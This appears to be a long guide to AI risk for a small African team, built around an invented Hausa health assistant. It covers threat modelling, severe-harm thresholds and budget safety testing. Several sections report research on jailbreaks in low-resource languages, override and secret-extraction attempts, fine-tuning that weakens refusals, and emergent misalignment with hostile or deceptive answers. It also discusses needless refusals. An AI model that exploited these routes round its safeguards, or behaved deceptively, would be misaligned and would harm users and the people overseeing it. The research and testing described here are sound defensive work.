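A threshold relative to GDP can exclude large losses. Kenya's GDP is about $130 billion, so a $5 billion loss there would not count, while a $41 million loss would count in São Tomé and Príncipe, Africa's smallest economy. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at $1 billion, which would include the Kenyan loss but not the one in São Tomé and Príncipe. Evaluators could include both losses by using whichever threshold is lower for each country.

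The amplification test can also miss the main source of risk. Ireri and colleagues justify it as a way to concentrate effort there, but a necessary cause need not be the main one. Suppose an AI system's dosing errors kill hundreds of people during a power cut because no nurse can check the instructions. Removing either the AI or the power cut would have prevented the deaths. A team using the test would focus on the AI, though a generator might be a cheaper remedy.

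Ireri and colleagues deliberately leave slow harm out of their definition by requiring harm to be sudden. They would treat 1,000 deaths spread over a decade as a social effect of AI that calls for other methods. In the invented example, the Hausa health assistant gives 20 dangerous answers a week, or about 1,000 a year. If one in fifty led to a death, the assistant would kill about 20 people a year and never meet the definition. The definition doesn't imply that such deaths matter less, so it conflicts with Orembo's position less than it first seems. But a team that used it to set priorities would overlook these deaths, which would be its worst problem.

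### Does misalignment take a different form in Africa?

Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what people intended. Ireri and colleagues conclude that it probably could not arise in a distinctly African way. The mathematics of training is the same everywhere, so a model can learn to exploit a badly chosen target as readily in Lagos as in London. Developers in Africa also use the same model designs as everyone else. Their data do differ, but the paper treats African data as part of the same range as all other human data. On this view, a failure that appears in Africa is a general one exposed by unfamiliar conditions, and fine-tuning on local data adds no new mechanism for misalignment.

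The argument is convincing for the mathematics and the model designs. It is weaker for data, because data from anywhere can count as part of the human range, and it is hard to imagine an observation that would refute the claim. The paper's main illustration also fits poorly. In it, someone could use a model with biological knowledge to design a toxic agent because the model's safeguards fail in some languages. That is mostly misuse, since a person supplies the harmful goal.

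Ireri and colleagues say that African conditions may expose failures in ways that other conditions do not. They don't claim that Africans will meet these failures first, which also depends on how much each group uses the model. Suppose a failure is ten times as likely in a Hausa conversation as in an English one, but people hold a thousand times as many conversations in English. The failure would then occur 100 times as often in English, and English speakers would probably meet it sooner. Hausa speakers would still face the greater danger per conversation, and their reports might reach nobody. A small team therefore can't assume that a model's good results in English will hold for its own users, but it doesn't need a separate theory of misalignment for Africa.

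### How much severe risk can a small developer influence?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over several rounds and showed each expert the others' reasoning. Assuming no new safety measures, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They put the chance for weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. They assigned most of the responsibility to the makers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues conclude that organisations further down the supply chain would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the worst harms.

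The probabilities deserve some scepticism, since specialists in a risk often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do, and 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. The study also didn't cover which measures work, so the conclusion about downstream organisations is an inference. The inference is reasonable because if the invented Hausa assistant refuses to explain how to make a poison, the user can download the same base model and ask it directly.

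Nobody has measured a small developer's share of severe risk, but invented figures show why it matters. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an AI disaster that kills 5,000 people, and the Hausa team could remove one ten-thousandth of that risk. Its work would save an expected 0.005 lives a year. If better escalation halved the 20 deaths a year from bad advice, it would save ten. Even if the disaster were certain, the team's work on it would save an expected half a life. The team's priorities therefore depend much more on how far it can reduce each harm than on how likely the disaster is.

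A team's share of responsibility grows when it adds something dangerous that wasn't available before. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, explain that people who modify a model can raise its risks by improving its abilities or weakening its safeguards, sometimes without meaning to. The danger may be greater if the original model is very capable or its weights are public. A university group that fine-tunes a strong model on virology papers and publishes the result bears more responsibility than a team whose chatbot only inherits the model's existing abilities.

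The answer can also change when the product is an agent, an AI system that takes actions itself, such as sending money or changing medical records. A chat assistant advises one person at a time, and that person can ignore it. An agent that handles payments for a hypothetical cooperative of 20,000 farmers could send every payout to the wrong account in one night. At $150 per farmer, the loss would be $3 million, well below the severe threshold even in São Tomé but ruinous for the farmers.

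Larger systems could reach the threshold for severe harm. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. Suppose, for illustration, that each clinic sees 50 patients a day and a faulty update mistakenly sends one in 200 home, or 3,500 patients over two weeks. If one in ten of those patients came to grave harm, the 350 cases would count as severe. A small developer that supplies part of such a system should plan for severe risk, especially if the software acts without a person's approval and a fault can harm many people before anyone can reverse it.

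### Four cheap ways to build a threat model

A threat model is a written account of how harm could happen, who could cause it and by what steps. People writing one have traditionally asked what an intelligent and determined enemy would do, a question Ireri and colleagues trace to military planning in the Second World War. This approach suits fraud and misuse, but not accidents such as giving a mother bad advice about her baby. Ireri and colleagues survey four methods that can also cover accidents.

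Reference class forecasting starts from what happened in similar past cases and then adjusts for what is new. The invented Hausa team could look up how often telephone health lines and older symptom checkers missed emergencies, then raise that rate to allow for the model's weaker Hausa. This takes a few days of desk research and protects against the builders' optimism. The method fails where nobody has recorded similar cases, which is common for African languages. The choice of comparison can also change the estimate a lot, because trained nurses on a telephone line are likely to miss fewer emergencies than an automated assistant.

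Structured expert elicitation collects probability estimates from experts under fixed rules. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a version in which each expert makes an estimate alone, the group discusses the results, each expert revises, and the organisers combine the revised figures. The exercise can be quite small. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a two-hour online workshop that split its experts into two groups, because groups of more than five tend not to use everyone's opinion. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, then five minutes to discuss.

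Ireri and colleagues suggest having AI specialists estimate what a model can do and local specialists estimate the consequences. The Hausa team could have an engineer meet with a nurse, a pharmacist and a community health worker. The method fails when the right people are missing or when participants overlook the same risks. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that few experts understand both AI and the field at risk, and that formal procedures are expensive. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) investigates language models as cheap substitutes for the experts, mainly on cybersecurity questions. This would probably work poorly for the Hausa team, because a model that misunderstands rural Hausa speakers is unlikely to predict accurately what will go wrong for them.

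In scenario planning, a group imagines several plausible futures and checks whether its plans would work in each. It takes an afternoon with users and health workers and doesn't require an internet connection. The Hausa team might imagine a cholera outbreak that increases messages tenfold, or the loss of a grant and, with it, the team's nurse. It should also consider people who never go online, since Ireri and colleagues point out that AI-generated falsehoods can reach them by radio, text message or word of mouth. The method doesn't produce probabilities, and a vivid scenario can distract the group from a duller but more likely one. It is also poorly suited to gradual decline, including the slow harms that concern Orembo.

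System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains its premise that most accidents in complex software systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, not with a broken part. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) describes four stages. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them, maps who controls what, works out how each controlling action could become unsafe, and then looks for the causes.

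STPA takes time and needs someone who knows the whole system. In a Google pilot that Mylius cites, two engineers worked on it part-time for five months. Google concluded that the same analysis, done at the start, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Two engineers are half of a four-person team, so a small team should begin with the worst losses, as Mylius suggests. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models to help draft the last two stages. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* warns that these tools bring hazards of their own, such as a report that goes out with unresolved errors, so someone who knows the clinic should check every entry.

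### System-theoretic process analysis of the invented assistant

For the hypothetical Hausa assistant, the worst loss is the death or serious injury of a user or a child. *Hazard Analysis of Health Information Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Kim, 2025) puts the same loss first for electronic health records. Another loss is that a user's family or neighbours learn about a private condition.

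A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are bad enough. The assistant has at least three:

- A user has described danger signs, and the latest advice is to wait.
- A user believes that help is coming, but nobody has seen the message.
- Someone other than the user can read the conversation.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that stating the opposite of a hazard produces a safety rule. For the hazard of waiting, the rule is that if a user has described a danger sign, the assistant must never leave them with advice to wait.

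The next step is to map who controls what. The team chooses the model version, the instructions and the escalation rules, and learns about problems from logs and complaints. The assistant generates the advice and triggers alerts to the nurse on duty, but its only information about the baby is what the user types. The nurse can take over the conversation, phone the user or contact a clinic, but only after receiving an alert. The user, perhaps together with whoever owns the phone or pays for transport, decides whether to travel before anyone in this chain has examined the baby.

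The analyst then takes each important action and asks how it could be unsafe. For two of the assistant's actions, the answers might look like this:

| How the action becomes unsafe | Telling the user to go to a clinic now | Alerting the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't happen | The assistant mistakes fast breathing for a cold and advises waiting | A message about convulsions triggers no alert |
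| It happens and causes harm | The family travels at night to a closed clinic | Trivial alerts flood the nurse, who starts to ignore them |
| It comes at the wrong time | The advice comes only after ten questions | The nurse sees the alert the next morning |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The assistant gives the warning once, then goes back to discussing home remedies | The assistant stays silent for the nurse, whose connection has dropped |

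The last stage looks for causes, and a lost connection is one of the most important. A user who loses their connection at least knows that no answer has come, but when the nurse's connection fails, the assistant carries on and may promise the user a call that nobody will make. The nurse can't tell whether the connection has failed or no messages have been sent. If one message in 100 needs the nurse, or 200 a week, and the nurse is offline a tenth of the time, about 20 urgent messages a week would reach nobody. That is as many as the assistant's dangerous answers, and the number would be higher if outages coincided with busy evenings.

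Ireri and colleagues conclude that relying on human intervention is often unsafe where resources are scarce, and recommend designs that stay safe without it. They cite work on Rwandan health care, and *Sociotechnical Approaches to Cyber Security in Emerging Nations* (2020) shows that the Rwandan case study was about cyber security. *A Case Study in the Application of STPA-sec and CHASSIS* (Kaberuka and Johnson, 2023) later applied a security version of STPA to health care in developing nations. Extending the conclusion to AI assistants is a sensible inference, because an alert goes unanswered when no nurse is available, whatever software sent it.

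The Hausa team could make the nurse's phone confirm every alert. If no confirmation came within five minutes, the assistant would tell the user that nobody was available and that the child should go to the nearest open clinic. It would also answer fewer kinds of questions while the nurse was offline. This default is safer, but some families will lose a day's income on a trip they didn't need to make.

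### A ranking for the invented assistant

The ranking below is based on how often a harm is likely to occur, how serious and permanent it is, and how much the team can do about it. It differs from the global ranking by the expert panel that Saeri and colleagues assembled. That panel placed overreliance and unsafe use 20th of 24 risks by severity, on a scale whose top level began at a million deaths. It also rated health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance, loss of privacy and discrimination, all of which are included below.

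The order also depends on whom the team asks. EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), an account of a webinar run by a Cape Town research group, asks who decides which harms count and who suffers them. The four developers will suffer few of these harms. A woman who hides her HIV treatment from her family might put privacy first, so the team should show users a draft of the order before settling it.

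1. Advice to wait in an emergency comes first because it can kill within hours, may happen every week, and depends heavily on instructions and escalation rules that the team controls.
2. An urgent message that reaches nobody may be just as common. It ranks slightly lower because the assistant has already recognised the danger and can still send the user to a clinic. It is also cheap to fix.
3. A wrong medicine or dose can be fatal too, and the antibiotics that became insecticides show how a translation error could cause it. The team can reduce this risk sharply by refusing to give doses, which it can't do with questions about symptoms.
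4. Exposure of private messages is probably rarer, but one leak could affect all 20,000 users, and nobody can take the information back.
5. Worse service for some users, such as speakers of less common dialects or people who need someone else to read the answers aloud, does its damage slowly. The team may not notice, because the people it fails are likely to stop using the assistant without complaining.
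6. Deliberate misuse, such as a request for instructions to make a poison, could be very serious, but the same base model is available to anyone. A basic refusal rule and a test of it are worth an afternoon.
7. Severe risk from the base model itself comes last because the team can do little about it beyond choosing the model carefully. It should move up the list before the team publishes a modified model, lets the assistant order medicines or make payments, or connects it to a national health system.

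## Do a model's built-in safeguards survive a new language or fine-tuning?

A team that builds on a base model inherits the refusals its maker trained into it, mostly in English. A Hausa product, for example, relies on those refusals in a language the maker may never have tested, often after the team has fine-tuned the model on its own data. Both the new language and the fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards. The measured effect depends on the model, the language and, to a considerable degree, who grades the answers.

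### How makers train refusals, and why they may not carry over

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. At that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse requests. The maker then trains it on examples of good answers, including refusals of harmful requests. Next, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the maker adjusts the model's parameters to make the preferred kind more likely. The model learns a tendency to refuse requests that resemble the ones in its training examples, rather than a list of banned topics.

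A model will refuse a harmful request in Hausa only if it recognizes the request as the same kind it refuses in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and traced failures to several causes. Low-resource languages make up little of the original training text, few native speakers contribute to the comparisons used in safety training, and the internal patterns that trigger a refusal in English transfer poorly to other languages.

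A model's grasp of a language and its ability to refuse harmful requests can fail separately. A model that knows almost no Hausa produces garbled text, which helps neither a patient nor someone planning a poisoning. Misuse becomes a risk when a model knows enough Hausa to answer a harmful request but not enough to recognise that it should refuse.

Yong, Menghini and Bach drew wide attention to this problem in 2023 with *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They put harmful requests to GPT-4 in languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and got harmful answers to 79% of them, compared with less than 15% in widely used languages. A request counted toward the 79% if it got a harmful answer in any one of several languages. Zulu had the highest rate of any single language, at about 53%. OpenAI has long since replaced that model, so these figures are now historical.

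### The joint test that included Kiswahili

National AI safety institutes and similar offices from nine governments or blocs, including Kenya, ran a joint test in the period up to February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute put questions in ten languages, including Kiswahili (Swahili), to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The full set had 699 questions on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override the model's instructions. A language model rated each answer, then people who knew the language checked the ratings and overruled those they disagreed with.

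On average, 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's were acceptable. Every language came within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 points.

The two models' Kiswahili results differed by up to 31 points in some categories, and for at least one model only about half of the answers to override attempts were acceptable. The Kenyan graders also saw failures that a pass rate would not show. Some answers gave part of an illegal procedure before declaring it illegal. Others refused to reveal a secret word and then revealed part of it. Some answers were in English, repeated the question or answered a different one.

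The test used one run per language, few graders and two models that are now old. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that Kenya's team graded the answers and wrote the Swahili analysis but did not choose the models or define the measures. The 31-point gap is probably the most useful result for a small team, because it shows that two respectable open-weight models can differ far more from each other in Swahili than either differs on average from its own English results.

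A much smaller test found a similar pattern. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the same 75 harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. None of the English answers was rated unsafe, but 35 of the 375 answers in the other languages were (9.3%), including eight of the 75 in Swahili. The requests were machine-translated, and a small guard model (a separate model that checks messages) graded the answers without a native speaker's review. Newer research on African languages found that models in the grader's family, Llama Guard, tend to miss harmful content, so the true rate could be higher.

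Gaikwad suggests that the gap between 79% in 2023 and 9.3% is consistent with progress in multilingual safety training. But the two tests used different models, requests and ways of counting, so comparing them can't establish how much progress there has been.

### Harmful answers, needless refusals and misunderstandings

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in English and African languages including Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic, with 543 plainly asked harmful questions per language. GPT-4.1 sorted the responses into three groups: harmful answers, refusals, and answers that were neither, usually because the model had misunderstood the question. The third group is needed because a test that records only whether the model did what an attacker wanted will count gibberish as a success for safety.

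The average share of harmful answers barely changed between English and the African languages, rising from about 16% to 17%. Refusals fell from 78% to 63%, while answers that were neither harmful nor refusals rose from 6% to 20%. Much of the drop in refusals therefore seems to come from models failing to understand the prompts.

Local content mattered as well as language. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 1% of an established set of English questions with Western settings, and to 7% of the same questions adapted to African settings, still in English. The adapted questions contained more detail, so the comparison is not exact. Even so, a translated American test would probably make a model look safer than it is in Kano.

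The human ratings are more worrying than the averages from GPT-4.1, the model used as a judge. Three native speakers of each of six languages graded the same set of answers from five models to 50 questions. Across the five models, the Hausa speakers judged 48% of answers harmful, 43% refusals and 10% neither. They judged 34% of GPT-5.2's Hausa answers harmful, while GPT-4.1 judged 10% or less harmful in each of the three larger sets of Hausa questions. The 50 questions may have been harder than the rest, and the researchers report no human ratings of English answers for comparison. But GPT-4.1's reassuring average still deserves little trust, because it agreed with the native speakers on only 70% of the Hausa answers and 57% of the Amharic ones.

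Agreement was better in Swahili, at 80%. In the institutes' joint test, the judge and the human graders disagreed on at most about 5% of Swahili answers. A simpler grading scheme may partly explain the difference. The Japanese team also noted that graders could see the judge's verdict, which may have biased their ratings towards it.

To measure needless refusals, Akinode and colleagues asked models 100 harmless questions that sound alarming. Averaged over the eight models with published results, refusals were about as common in Hausa (44%) as in English (48%), but off-target answers rose from 13% in English to 24% in Hausa, and useful answers fell from 40% to 32%. The English refusal rate is surprisingly high, and the human ratings cover only the study's harmful questions, so the comparison between languages is safer to use than the rates themselves.

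For the invented Hausa health assistant, this breakdown matters more than an overall safety score. A parent who asks how many paracetamol tablets would poison a toddler may be asking because the child has just swallowed some. A refusal could be as dangerous as a wrong answer, and an off-target reply about headaches could be worse because it looks like help. The team's highest-ranked harm, advice to wait in an emergency, begins with misunderstanding, which most refusal tests barely cover. Lemofouet and colleagues cite research by Inuwa-Dutse in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, described toxic local products in Hausa as safe for people. Such an error is dangerous even when nobody is trying to get around the model's safeguards.

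Safeguards may weaken in a new language partly because models are worse at recognising violations in it. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven general-purpose models could tell if a conversation broke a set of safety rules. Language models wrote the rules and conversations, starting from questions by 155 African specialists, including doctors, teachers and lawyers. The test used F1, a score out of 100 that drops both when a model misses violations and when it raises false alarms. The models scored 94 to 99 in English, but 65 to 81 when the rules and conversations were in ten African languages.

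Six of the seven models did better when the rules stayed in English and only the conversation was in an African language. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, rose from 77 to 88. Machine translation may be part of the reason. In Hausa, it handled the rules much worse than the conversations, although the researchers removed the poorest translations. Either way, keeping the standing instructions in English is an easy default for a small team unless a test shows that Hausa instructions work better.

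In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found that many answers in ten African languages, including Hausa, were too garbled or incomplete to be useful to an attacker. They call this "incidental non-assistance" and warn that it can make a weak model look safe. A model can therefore become more dangerous as its language improves. Between Grok-3 and Grok-4.3, off-target answers to one set of Amharic questions in TukaBench fell from 50% to 27%, while harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%. A team that fine-tunes a model to improve its Hausa should expect some garbled replies to become clear answers, and should check which of those requests the model ought to refuse.

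### Why harmless training data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters so that the answers in the new dataset become more likely. Suppose the Hausa team collects 10,000 good answers about fever, vaccines and pregnancy. These all train the model to help, without any examples of refusals. The parameters that produce refusals can shift as a side effect, and the team will not detect this by measuring whether the health answers improve.

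Refusals seem especially easy to disturb because they depend heavily on how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. If fine-tuning makes the model more likely to start with helpful content, the rest of the answer tends to continue that way.

A 2023 paper, also led by Qi, showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the developer means no harm. The researchers fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful answers rose from about 5% to 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from under 1% to about 16% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Both models are obsolete, but the way fine-tuning weakens safeguards does not depend on a model's age.

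Fine-tuning a model on a new language can also weaken its safeguards. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which this happened with a new or invented language, even though the data were harmless. Many African teams fine-tune models in a similar way.

In tests by Azime and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored 36 out of 100 for handling risk in African languages and 78 in English. AfriqueQwen3.5, a version of the same size adapted to African languages, scored 51 and 70. The adaptation seems to have made the model's behaviour better in the languages that matter to its users and somewhat worse in English, though the two versions may also differ in other parts of their training.

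### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on bad data can do broader damage than fine-tuning on harmless data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would like for humanity. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the training requests explained that the flawed code was for a security class, which suggests that the apparent ill intent mattered, not just the bad code.

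*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) describes a case closer to a health team's work, in which models were trained on bad advice about medicine and other subjects. Up to 40% of their answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The effect appeared even in models with half a billion parameters, which are small enough for a phone.

These experiments used data that were bad throughout. A few mistranslated drug names in the Hausa team's 10,000 answers would probably not make the assistant hostile, but they would still be a serious problem because someone might act on them. Hostility is a more realistic risk for a team that buys or generates thousands of medical answers without checking any. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the effect, so a team that notices the problem can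 probably repair it. However, a test confined to health questions might not reveal it.

### What the remedies cost and how far they work

Mixing safety examples into the training data is the most direct remedy. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi et al., 2023) found that a few hundred examples, about 3% of the training set, made a model substantially safer. With too many, the model began to refuse harmless questions that resembled harmful ones. In their 2023 experiments, Qi and colleagues found that mixing in safety examples reduced the damage without fully undoing it.

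The training examples should include the users' language. Azime and colleagues fine-tuned small models on harmless and harmful requests paired with suitable answers, and proper refusals replaced garbled replies. For Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, the F1 score for telling harmful from harmless requests in African languages rose from 76 to 87. Also training the models to label each request helped Tiny Aya but made AfriqueQwen's answers worse, so the simpler training is better to try first.

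For 10,000 training examples, the cost would be about $300. A 3% share is 300 pairs of requests and answers, or 600 short texts, and TukaBench's translation and correction cost $0.50 per question. The Hausa team may not need to pay this, since AfriGuard includes 948 Hausa training requests with matching answers. If the team copies refusals from a larger model instead, it should remove the vague ones, because one experiment in the review by Lemofouet and colleagues found that ambiguous refusals raised the success of attacks by up to 16.6 points.

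Training fewer parameters also saves money. The usual method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters, often less than 1% of the total, so training can fit on one rented chip. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that in programming and mathematics, LoRA usually fell short of full training on the new task but preserved more of the model's other abilities. A model adapted to Hausa with LoRA may therefore learn the language less well than it would with full training. LoRA does not guarantee safety, because Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with an extremely small set of added parameters. Its most dependable benefit is that the team can remove the added parameters and get the original model back.

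*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu et al., 2024) found that models stayed safer when developers left the standing safety instructions out during fine-tuning and put them back for actual use. This reduced the damage to safety but did not remove it. One of the datasets consisted of medical conversations. The measure is free, and developers can check whether it works for a given model with one extra test.

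Retesting after each run is the only way for the team to learn whether the other remedies worked, though it doesn't prevent harm itself. Gaikwad ran his whole six-language test in about two hours on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory. Human grading costs more. At TukaBench's rate of $0.20 per answer, three people could each grade the same 100 answers for $60 in total. A test of 100 questions will reveal a large loss of safety but miss a small one. A rise from two harmful answers to 12 is very unlikely to be chance, while a rise from two to five easily could be. The team has to keep the questions out of the training data, because otherwise the test will measure what the model has memorized.

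If the Hausa team can afford only two of these, it should add the safety examples and retest. It will probably use LoRA anyway to save on computing costs.

### API and open-weight models compared

The table gives results for newer models in TukaBench. The figures are percentages of plainly asked harmful questions, averaged over six African languages. The model judge graded the responses.

| Model | Access | Harmful answer | Refusal | Neither |
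|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | API | 2 | 54 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | API | 8 | 80 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | API | 9 | 83 | 8 |
| Grok-4.3 | API | 12 | 78 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | API | 33 | 43 | 24 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Open-weight | 8 | 77 | 15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Open-weight | 11 | 68 | 21 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open-weight | 17 | 69 | 15 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | Open-weight | 19 | 61 | 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open-weight | 22 | 60 | 18 |

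API models were not consistently safer than the others. Qwen 3.5 27B did about as well as the best-known API models, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper API model, did worst, with harmful answers rising from 14% in English to 33%. GPT-5.2 is probably somewhat safer than its figure suggests, because the researchers had removed many questions that it easily refused. Gemini's 44% may include polite changes of subject as well as misunderstandings, since 22% of its English answers fell into the same column. Differences of a few percentage points are not meaningful, given the judge's record.

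Model size seems to matter more. Azime and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade the safety of 2,500 answers per model, with scores out of 100. In African languages, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 97 and Gemini 3.6 Flash 83, both accessed through APIs. Gemma 4 31B scored 69, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 32, compared with 76 in English. Luna's top score calls for some caution because the grader is also an OpenAI model, but the gap between the large and small open-weight models does not depend on that score. Small models are the cheapest for a small team to run on its own machine, but their safeguards weaken the most in its users' languages.

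These tests cover chat. For agents, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in December that an independent tracker had found large differences between leading models, with open-weight models doing worst. A team whose product will send payments or change records should give this finding more weight than the table.

The maker of an API model can fix a weakness or add checks outside the model without any work by the team using it. With an open-weight model, the team has to fix the faults itself. But tests of an API model can go out of date without warning. The TukaBench researchers, for example, lost access to Grok-3 and Grok-4 midway through their study.

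For the Hausa team, the evidence favours starting with an open-weight model of around 30 billion parameters on rented hardware, with one strong API model for comparison. It could choose between them as follows:

1. Rule out models whose licence, price or handling of private messages makes them unusable, and keep three.
2. Write about 100 questions with a nurse and Hausa speakers. Half should be ordinary health questions, including danger signs, and the rest should divide between harmful requests and harmless questions that sound alarming. Include some that mix Hausa and English, as users do.
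3. Put the same questions to each model in Hausa and in English, with the standing instructions the product will use.
4. Have two Hausa speakers sort the answers into good, harmful, needlessly refused and misunderstood, without seeing the model's name or any automatic grade. The nurse should check the medical content.
5. Reject any model that misses danger signs, however well it refuses. Among the rest, compare harmful answers first and needless refusals second.
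6. Fine-tune only if the best model's Hausa is not good enough. Repeat the same questions afterwards, and go back to the earlier version if harmful answers or missed danger signs have increased.

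## How can a small team test its system on a small budget?

The 100 questions a team uses to choose a base model test only the model, but users deal with a whole product, including its instructions, filters and escalation rules. Testing the product takes more questions and several rounds, because the team will keep changing it until release. Computing is a small part of the cost, most of which goes to the people who write the questions and read the answers.

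IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes two kinds of testing. Output testing checks the product's answers without examining how it produced them. Component testing examines the parts of the system to find the cause of a bad answer. The guide covers five risks: false statements, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and manipulation by users. A small team should start with output testing and test components only when something fails.

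### From a ranked harm to a test case

Some teams start building a test before they know what worries them. At a February 2026 panel reported in Digital Watch's *Driving Social Good with AI* (2026), Mala Kumar of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence described a Nigerian health care organisation that wanted its own benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, but couldn't say whether it was worried about false statements in Yoruba, bias in Hausa or something else. Kumar recommends red teaming first, in which people who know the subject try to make the system fail, and then building the benchmark from the failures they find. The invented Hausa team could do its red teaming in a day with its nurse, an engineer and a few mothers, using its ranked list of harms to decide what to test most thoroughly.

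The team then writes a set of test situations for each harm. If the harm is that the assistant tells someone to wait in an emergency, the nurse lists the signs that should send a person to a clinic, such as convulsions or a baby who can't feed. The team varies who is writing, how they describe the sign and what else they mention. In one case, a grandmother writes that the baby's chest sinks in when he breathes, and asks which herbs are good for a cough. The team also decides what the assistant must do to pass, which in this case is to tell her to take him to a clinic now.

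The team might write 600 prompts: 300 about emergencies, 120 about medicines and doses, and 60 each on privacy, deliberate misuse and harmless questions that sound alarming. It can switch off the nurse's phone to test what happens when she is unreachable.

Native speakers should write the prompts. Vij and colleagues concluded from the safety institutes' joint test that literal translation is not enough. English names left in a translated question, for example, turned it into a mixture of two languages. Dias describes how evaluators adapted a common English-language bias test for India because the original ignored caste. Before they could run an experiment, they checked every question template by hand, had people confirm that it made sense in India, translated it into seven languages, had translators check the results and devised new measures. For a product with a narrow purpose, writing new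 questions in Hausa is probably quicker than adapting an existing test.

The Hausa team needs three versions of each prompt: the standard Hausa of Kano, the Sokoto dialect, and the mixture of Hausa and English that many people type. Comparing results across the versions will show whether some users get worse service. The people who write and grade the misuse cases will read unpleasant material. Akinode and colleagues warned their annotators in advance, showed them the hardest examples before they agreed to take part, and stayed available by chat, all of which a small team can do for free.

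### What counts as a pass

The team should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any answers, because it will be tempted to excuse near misses afterwards. IMDA rejects a universal pass mark, since a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than one that handles customer enquiries. The team needs one rule for passing a single answer and another for passing a whole version of the product.

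Whether a reply passes depends on the harm being tested. In an emergency, a reply passes if it tells the user early on to go to a clinic, uses Hausa they will understand, and never suggests waiting. A reply to a harmless question fails if it refuses or doesn't address the question. A reply to a request for poison instructions passes if it clearly refuses. Garbled replies get their own label because they are not refusals.

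Whether a refusal passes or fails a test depends on the product's purpose. Tarunima Prabhakar, who works on online harms in India, told the panel about a group supporting people with HIV that wanted adolescents to be able to discuss sexual health, a subject most base models avoid. Even a polite refusal to discuss it would fail that group's test.

Even careful grading rules leave some answers hard to judge. The institutes in the joint test had to add a "not applicable" label partway through, and graders sometimes changed their verdict when they reread an answer. A small team can have two people grade the same 30 answers, discuss every disagreement and rewrite the rules before grading the rest.

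The rule for a build sets the conditions it must meet before release. The Hausa team might require that it miss no emergencies, invent no doses, refuse at most 5% of harmless questions, and perform no more than five points worse in any one language than in the others. These limits are judgements about acceptable harm, so the nurse and some users should help to set them.

### Running the test, fixing faults and running it again

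The team runs every prompt through the complete product with the settings users will get, and saves each reply with the build number and date. A model can answer the same question differently on different days, so the team runs the emergency prompts several times. Vij and colleagues recommend repeated runs for this reason.

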